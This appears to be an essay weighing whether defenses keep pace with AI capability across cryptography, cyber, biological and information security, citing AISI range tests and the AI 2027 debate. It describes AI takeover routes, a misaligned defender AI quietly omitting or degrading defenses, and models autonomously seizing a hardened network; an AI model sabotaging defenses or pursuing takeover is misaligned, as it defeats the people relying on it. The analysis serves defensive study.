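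Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official American standards for resisting quantum computers, but they now plan to replace their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

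The next day, Drake and Antonio Sanso published a warning on the Ethereum Foundation's blog about BN254, an elliptic curve that many zero-knowledge proofs depend on. Some calculations on an elliptic curve are easy to do but very hard to reverse. CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026) quotes their conclusion: "BN254 should now be treated as insecure, including against classical, non-quantum attackers." Nobody had reported a theft. The joint statement names no algorithm, so it does not confirm that BN254 was among the weaknesses the AI companies found.

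Specialists already knew that BN254 was weaker than intended. Zellic's *BN254 security level*, part of an older security audit, put it at about 102 bits instead of 128 because mathematicians had improved a known method of attack. Zcash, a cryptocurrency designed for privacy, had moved to a different curve for this reason. The audit did not consider BN254 to be in direct danger, since a machine doing 10^18 steps a second would need about 160,000 years for 2^102 steps. The same machine could finish in one year only if the attack took about 2^85 steps. If well-funded attackers can break BN254 now, as Drake believes, the 102-bit estimate was far too high.

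### A pool that nobody can repair

Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, is especially exposed to forged proofs. A user deposits a fixed amount and keeps a secret note. To withdraw the money to a new address, the user later supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they made one of the deposits without revealing which one. Someone who could forge such a proof could withdraw money without having deposited any. The theft would look like an ordinary withdrawal, because the service is designed to hide which deposit is being paid out.

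The four pools held about $444 million, and Drake noted that a single forged proof could drain them. Nobody can repair the service, because its creators made its programs impossible to change, so users could protect their money only by withdrawing it. CoinLab reports that they withdrew about 5,150 ether in the first three hours, a pace that would empty the pools in about a week. Anyone who misses the warning or has lost their secret note could lose their entire deposit.

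This is an awkward case for d/acc, because Tornado Cash has gone further than most software in removing central control. Its design protects users from an owner who might steal their money or obey a government's order to freeze it, but it also prevents anyone from fixing a mistake. Some other applications that use BN254 can change their programs after a vote, which allows emergency repairs but could also let a majority rob everyone else. A delay between the vote and the change would give users who disagreed time to leave, but it is also dangerous when an attack may be close.

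Ethereum itself was in less trouble. Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the foundation considered the blockchain and ordinary wallets safe. But Buterin was worried about BLS12-381, the curve that Ethereum's validators use. Validators are the computers that approve new transactions, and someone who could forge enough of their signatures could approve false transactions. Halvorsen (2026) reports in *Buterin Says Ethereum Validator Crypto Is No Longer Comfortably Safe* that Buterin described breaking this curve as "maybe within nation-state reach". The two statements are compatible, since users had nothing to do yet but developers did. Zcash had also moved to BLS12-381 when BN254 began to look weak.

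Buterin said that Ethereum's developers had reworked their plans around *hash-based cryptography*. A hash function scrambles data of any length into a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse. It has much less mathematical structure than an elliptic curve, so an attacker has less to exploit. However, hash-based signatures are larger and harder to combine. They typically take a few thousand bytes each, while a validator's current signature takes 96 bytes and thousands of them combine easily into one.

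One solution is to replace a large batch of signatures with a short proof that all of them are valid. That proof must also avoid the weak curves, so the change depends on better proof systems. In *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025), the Ethereum Foundation had already announced a shift in this field from speed to security. Proving that a block of Ethereum transactions is correct had once taken 16 minutes, but had become fast enough to keep up with the blockchain. The remaining task was to make such proofs safe enough for Ethereum to depend on.

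No attack had been published when Buterin assessed BLS12-381, and his assessment relied on rumors he could not verify, according to Halvorsen. Nine Bitcoin developers had said on 3 December that they knew of no concrete attack and had no private information. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods, which is reasonable while hundreds of millions of dollars sit in programs that nobody can repair. Naming the affected systems would be less risky than publishing the methods, because people would learn what to replace without learning how to attack it. Until the systems are named, two companies and one government will know more about their weaknesses than the people who maintain them, which is the kind of dependence d/acc was meant to reduce.

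### What formal verification can prove

Buterin's main hope for software security is AI-assisted formal verification. Programmers write a precise specification of what a program must do, and a mathematical proof then shows that the program meets it. Unlike testing, a proof can cover every situation the program might face. Such proofs used to take experts too long for most projects, but AI can now do much of the work.

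AI makes mistakes too, but a false proof is easier to catch than other kinds of error. The Ethereum Foundation used several AI agents to look for flaws in Ethereum's software. bitbank's *Ethereum Foundation、AIでバリデーターノード停止につながる脆弱性を発見・修正*, a Japanese summary of the project, reports that the agents found a real flaw in the system validators use to exchange messages. An attacker could have used it to shut down validators remotely, and developers fixed it. The agents also reported flaws that did not exist, with persuasive explanations and attack code that looked like it worked, so people had to check every report. A small, trusted program can check each step of a proof and reject the proof if any step is wrong, so programmers can use a proof from an AI they don't trust.

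Programmers still have to check that the AI has proved the right thing. Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin sees AI-assisted verification as path to safer Ethereum code* lists limits that Buterin acknowledges. A proof may leave out some cases, or the specification may be wrong. Hardware can also leak secrets in ways the proof does not cover, such as through the time or electricity a calculation takes. Buterin expects programmers to put the most important functions in a small "security core" that they verify very strictly, and to be less strict about the rest.

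The weakness in BN254 shows another limit of verification. Suppose somebody had verified that Tornado Cash pays out if and only if it receives a valid proof. The program could satisfy this specification and still pay a thief, because a forged proof would pass the same check as a real one. A better specification would require the program to pay only people who had made a deposit. But nobody could prove that the program meets this one without assuming that forging a BN254 proof is practically impossible, and Drake and Sanso no longer accept that assumption.

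Formal verification is therefore a strong defense against faulty code, such as the flaw in the validators' messages, but it gives no protection when the underlying mathematical problem turns out to be easier to solve than people thought. It can make the damage easier to contain, because developers have to state the assumptions behind a verified program. When a curve like BN254 fails, they could search for every program that assumes it is safe and replace the curve in those they can still change.

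## Whether defenses keep pace with AI capability

The 2025 essay added a standard of timing, under which a defense counts only if it is ready before the capability it has to withstand. Buterin worried that rivalry between proprietary companies distracts people from making sure that defensive technologies "come fast enough to be there to protect us" in a world with superintelligent AI. Timing matters for every defense in his program because each one works only once it is in use. Formal verification, for example, protects a hospital only after the hospital has installed verified software.

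The essay doesn't measure progress against the standard. It lists a year of advances: open-source vaccines that outsiders can verify, wider recognition of the value of healthy indoor air, the continued success of Community Notes, a breakout year for prediction markets, and the use of zero-knowledge proofs in government identity documents and social media. These are good signs, but they are hard to compare with a deadline, since indoor air still has to be cleaned and the vaccines still have to be manufactured.

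Buterin also described ways an AI might take over the world and matched each with a defense. Cyber defense would counter an AI that hacks computers, biological defense one that creates a "super-plague", and information defense one that persuades people to trust it or to distrust each other. He described no takeover route for physical defense, the program's fourth area, to counter, although an AI that controlled enough drones or robots could use force.

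### Two deadlines

Buterin estimates that abilities spread from supercomputers to laptops in about five years. If he is right, each defense has two deadlines, the first when the leading laboratories and governments have a dangerous ability and the second when anyone with a laptop has it.

Suppose frontier AI systems become dangerous in year 3, laptops can run equally dangerous systems by year 8 without a pause, and defenses are ready in year 8. A two-year pause would delay the danger from frontier systems to year 5, still three years before the defenses are ready. Even without the pause, the defenses would be ready just in time for the danger from laptop users.

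Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Who has the dangerous AI | Danger arrives | Defenses ready | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers, no pause | Year 3 | Year 8 | 5 years late |
| Frontier developers, two-year pause | Year 5 | Year 8 | 3 years late |
| Frontier developers, two-year pause that delays defenses by a year | Year 5 | Year 9 | 4 years late |
| Laptop users, no pause, five-year lag | Year 8 | Year 8 | Just in time |
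| Laptop users, no pause, one-year lag | Year 4 | Year 8 | 4 years late |
| Criminals renting servers, six-month lag | Year 3.5 | Year 8 | 4.5 years late |

The reassuring result for laptops assumes a five-year lag, which may be too long. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single high-end gaming chip could run models about as good as the best ones of six to twelve months earlier. That estimate relies on benchmarks, where small models often look better than they do in long, messy work, so the real lag is probably longer than a year. But criminals don't have to wait for laptops to catch up, because they can rent a server and run an open-weight model that is only some months behind the frontier. The laptop deadline matters mainly because nobody can cut off a laptop user by closing an account.

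A pause would help less if it also delayed defenders by depriving them of AI. If a two-year pause delayed defenses by a year, half its benefit would be lost.

Nobody knows when the danger will arrive or when defenses will be ready. If the danger is equally likely to arrive in any of the next ten years, defenses that are ready in year 8 have a 30% chance of being in time, since the danger would have to arrive in year 8, 9 or 10. Finishing them in year 6 would raise the chance to 50%, and so would delaying the danger by two years. A year gained either way is worth the same, so the readiness test doesn't favor accelerating defenses over a pause. The choice depends on the difficulty and downsides of each, and on whether one interferes with the other.

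### Whether AI helps defenders as much

AI could bring forward both dates, which the example treats as independent. Buterin argued this in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025), which replies to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario's darker ending, a misaligned AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin objected that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

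He estimated that better air would cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, immediate detection threefold, and stimulating the immune system 1.5-fold. Together these make an 18-fold reduction. One person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so with that reduction each case would cause at most one more, and an outbreak could not grow.

These figures are Buterin's own rough guesses for a case in which everyone has the defenses. If each defense covered only half of all transmission, better air would reduce transmission 1.6-fold instead of fourfold, because half of it would be unchanged and the other half would fall to a quarter of its previous level. The other two reductions would shrink to 1.5-fold and 1.2-fold, and the combined reduction would be 2.9-fold instead of 18-fold. Most of the protection therefore comes from the second half of the installation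 work, which is usually slower.

Buterin conceded that it would be unrealistic to deploy many of his measures quickly in today's world. In the LessWrong discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own scenario and predicted that he would struggle to explain who builds and distributes the protective tools. Kokotajlo argued that nobody could make some of them until 2028, and that by then the leading AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

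Kokotajlo's more basic objection was that there may be no trustworthy AI to do the work. If every advanced AI is misaligned, the defenders' AI could quietly leave out whatever would stop a takeover. Abram Demski, another commenter, added that it could produce poor versions of those defenses. Tom Davidson replied that slow construction hinders an attacker as well. If both a takeover and the defenses against it take years of physical building, a trustworthy AI that is six months behind might still arrive in time.

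Kokotajlo's objection is strong against defenses that people plan to get from a future superintelligence, but much weaker against an air filter installed in 2026, which will work whether or not the AI of 2030 is honest. Buterin also thought an incomplete defense could deter an AI that already held a strong position and had a lot to lose, if there was a high chance that its attack would partly fail.

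### Cyber defense is behind for now

Buterin was most optimistic about software. He expected defenders to have a strong advantage in the long run, because developers will use AI to find bugs before they release a program. He granted that a superintelligent bug finder would cause a lot of trouble in the short term if only attackers had it. His evidence for the long run included a downward trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, but the trend came from an AI-generated survey and assumed top-quality security techniques, and most organizations run much worse code.

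AI has already made bugs easier to find. In early November 2026 Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. He added that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had earlier warned organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", The Record reported.

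A security update protects people only after they install it. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that the update repaired. Suppose a hospital takes 30 days to install updates, and attackers used to need 40 days to exploit a flaw they had found this way, so the hospital was safe from these attacks. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the hospital is vulnerable for the last 28 days before it installs each update, even though it installs them as fast as before.

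Patching faster has its own risks, because a hurried update can break a working system. The director of national intelligence blamed the rush to patch for an outage at the US National Security Agency in November, according to the Associated Press's "Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes" (November 2026).

Attackers have fewer such worries. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, describes an argument by Dave Chismon of the NCSC that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's AI can try a hundred things on somebody else's network and lose nothing if 99 fail. A hospital can't let an AI disconnect equipment whenever it suspects an intruder. AI does help with less drastic work. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, describes how it can strengthen systems and improve the detection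 of threats, and Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents with AI of its own. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models.)

In September, when Chismon wrote, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, however, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers were repurposing software built for authorized security tests and running it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

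The NCSC gave no count, but it said the attackers were using no new weaknesses, their tools were noisy and easy to detect, and good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This supports Buterin's view that defense is possible. It is less encouraging about readiness, because these defenses are years old and many organizations still have not adopted them. A forgotten password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now give an attacker access within minutes.

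Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's "Double Trouble" (November 2026). The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than seven to about 52. Many of the breaches may involve AI, but the figures don't show how many. They also count reports rather than attacks, so if a thief breaks into one company that stores data for fifty others, all fifty may have to report it.

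The clearest evidence about what attackers may soon be able to do comes from tests of AI models on Zero Energy. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps to resemble the network of a firm doing sensitive research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate zones, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The builders planted no attack route. Each model started with network access but no password, and had to gain administrative control of the research zone.

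Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, passed the UK's hardest cyber test in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newest model succeeded 12 out of 12 times. The five-hour run was much faster than usual, as Zorz gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior that AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks.

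In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Less than eight months later, AISI announced that models could defeat a hardened network. The speed of this change matters as much as the result, because few organizations can rebuild their security in that time.

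The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and a Windows feature that protects passwords. No person or AI was watching for intruders. A mistake in the network's setup let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The systems also lacked patches issued since September, a serious weakness when suppliers fix hundreds of flaws at a time. The result therefore shows that hardening alone doesn't keep these models out, but the test didn't measure how they would do against an alert team with current software.

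In an earlier forecast for the years to 2027, NCSC correctly predicted that AI would mostly improve existing methods of attack rather than create new ones. It also expected that, in the near term, only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. A $168 attack makes that doubtful, although ordinary users would still have to get past the OpenAI models' safeguards. The agency's tone had changed by the day AISI published its results, when NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organizations that the progress of frontier models had changed their risks.

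Defenses are currently falling behind attacks. Attacks are rising, and AI has weakened some of the cryptography that well-written programs depend on. The long run could still go as Buterin expects, since every repaired flaw leaves one fewer for attackers to find. The number of patches alone doesn't measure that progress, because a thousand repairs could fix most of a program's flaws or only a small part of them.

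The method biologists use to count fish in a lake can also estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered in a program. Suppose two teams search the same program independently. One finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 40 appear on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about 40% of all flaws, which suggests a total of 200. The teams have found 140 between them, so about 60 remain. If this estimate of remaining flaws falls from year to year, defenders are gaining. The estimate will be too low if both teams use similar AI models, because similar models tend to find the same flaws.

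A proper measure would also need tests like Zero Energy in which attackers face AI-assisted defenders, and monthly counts of real attacks based on a consistent definition. The most useful number for a hospital might be how long it takes to install an update compared with how long attackers take to exploit the flaw it fixes.

### Biological defense lacks a measure

The best evidence on whether AI helps amateurs with dangerous biology comes from "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology" (Hong et al., February 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the help of AI models or only the internet. The tasks were harmless but required skills needed to make a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, as did five of the 76 without it.

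The trial found no significant benefit from AI, but so few people succeeded in either group that it could easily have missed one. Even if 12 people in the AI group had succeeded, more than double the rate of the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant by the usual standard. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference that narrowly missed significance.

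The models in the trial are also well over a year old. Anthropic has two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for novel ones. In "System Card: Claude Opus 5.5" (September 2026), it treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in "Fable and Mythos 5.2" (November 2026) but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden advance before it happened.

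When a model reaches a threshold, its developer adds safeguards. But reaching the threshold doesn't show how many more people could make a weapon, so it doesn't provide the date required for the readiness test. The thresholds also apply to only one company's models, and Anthropic's safeguards don't apply to a comparable open-weight model released some months later.

Defensive progress is easier to see but slow. One defensive technology is *far-UVC*, ultraviolet light at a wavelength of about 222 nanometers, which kills microbes but hardly penetrates the outer layer of human skin. In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, Eadie and colleagues (2022) released bacteria into a test room and found that far-UVC lamps reduced the amount in the air by about 98%.

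Results in ordinary buildings are much weaker. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested germicidal ultraviolet light, the wider family to which far-UVC belongs, in four South Australian care homes, alternating which parts of each home had the lamps on. They found no significant difference in respiratory infections in the main comparison, but about 12% fewer infections a week in a second analysis. Buterin's fourfold improvement from better air would mean 75% fewer. Better lamps and filters in more rooms might close some of that gap, but people also infect each other at close range, where cleaning a room's air helps less.

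Engineers have already agreed on a target for filtration and ventilation. In 2023 the American engineering society ASHRAE published Standard 241, which specifies how much clean air a building should supply per person during an outbreak. But the standard is voluntary unless a government or owner adopts it. Most existing buildings would need new equipment or more powerful fans, and their owners would pay for protection that mostly benefits visitors.

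The best precedent for an open vaccine is Corbevax, a covid vaccine that researchers at Texas Children's Hospital and Baylor College of Medicine developed without patenting it. An Indian company manufactured it, and tens of millions of people received it. India authorized it in December 2021, a year after the first covid vaccines became available elsewhere. Corbevax shows that an open vaccine can reach a large population, but that openness alone doesn't make a vaccine available quickly.

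The US government has since reduced its support for fast vaccines. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. These vaccines are among the quickest to redesign for a new virus, so the decision probably delayed readiness.

In Buterin's story set in 2042, most buildings already filter their air heavily, and an outbreak dies out after about 60% of people follow simple advice from their air testers. He didn't offer the story as a forecast, but if defenses did take until 2042, they would come more than a decade after superintelligence if it arrived in 2030, and only just in time for the middle of the Forecasting Research Institute panel's range.

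It is unclear whether biological defense is keeping pace with the threat. The technology is improving, but there is no good estimate of how quickly the threat is growing, and few people are tracking how much of the defense is in place. To estimate the threat, researchers would have to repeat the laboratory trial with current models, enough participants, and some people who already have basic training, since they are more likely than novices to benefit from advice. To track the defense, governments could record the share of crowded indoor spaces that meet the clean-air standard. They could also run unannounced drills to measure how many days it takes to detect a harmless test organism after its release, and to get from a new genetic sequence to the first million doses of a vaccine.

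### Information defense arrives late

Researchers have studied Community Notes more than most information defenses. In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) studied about 40,000 posts on X. They estimated how far each post with a note would have spread without it by combining data on similar posts that had none. Notes reduced reposts by about 46% after they were attached, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life.

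The difference is due to timing. If a note cuts later reposts by 46% but total reposts by only 12%, roughly a quarter of the reposts would have come after the note. An equally convincing note that appeared halfway through the post's spread would cut the total by about 23%.

The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, found in 2025 that X had published fewer than one in ten of the notes people had written. Getting raters from across the political spectrum to agree takes time. In 2025, X began allowing AI programs to write notes, though people still decide which ones to publish. AI-written notes will help with posts that nobody has corrected, but they could also leave raters with a longer queue.

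AI can also persuade people directly. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 language models. Additional training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models' claims less accurate. This fits Wei Dai's worry that manipulation is easier to train than protection.

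The same technology can correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that argued against it (*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, 2024). Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This partly answers Yudkowsky's question about where to find an AI that talks people out of delusions. Researchers can build one for conspiracy theories, but believers have little reason to start such a conversation outside a paid study.

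Buterin wanted a defense that demanded less of the user. In *My response to AI 2027*, he proposed that people run a personal AI on their own devices that acts in their interest and warns them about manipulation. He cited Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans for suspicious links and rumors on the user's phone. Since universal adoption would take too long, he suggested that protecting politicians, officials and key programmers might be enough in an emergency. These priorities make sense when time is short, but they leave out the voters who elect the politicians.

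Prediction markets are supposed to help people judge what is likely to be true, but their results are mixed. Clinton and Huang (2025) compared the main platforms' markets on the 2024 American election and found that 93% pointed to the right outcome on PredictIt, which limits how much each person can bet, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on the much larger Polymarket. The platforms asked different questions, so the scores aren't a fair ranking, but they don't suggest that more money leads to better forecasts.

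Prediction markets can also mislead if someone pays to move their prices. For *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi placed random bets in 817 markets on Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money. Other traders partly reversed the price changes, but the effect was still detectable 60 days later. Markets with more traders were harder to manipulate. This is reassuring for a market on a presidential election, but less so for one on whether a small town has an outbreak, which is the kind of question the market is about in Buterin's 2042 story.

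Each of these studies measures one tool, and none compares the growth of AI persuasion with the growth of protection against it. Whether information defenses are keeping pace is therefore unmeasured too, although the delay in Community Notes is a bad sign. Researchers could test this directly by exposing people to a persuasive AI, giving only some of them a protective AI, and repeating the experiment whenever a better model of either kind appeared.

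Such a test would have to include both true and false claims. Suppose a protective AI raises the share of false claims that people reject from 50% to 80%, but also raises the share of true claims they reject from 10% to 40%. If half the claims are true, people judge 70% of all claims correctly with or without the AI. A test that used only false claims would show a large improvement, even though the AI had only made people more likely to reject any claim, true or false.
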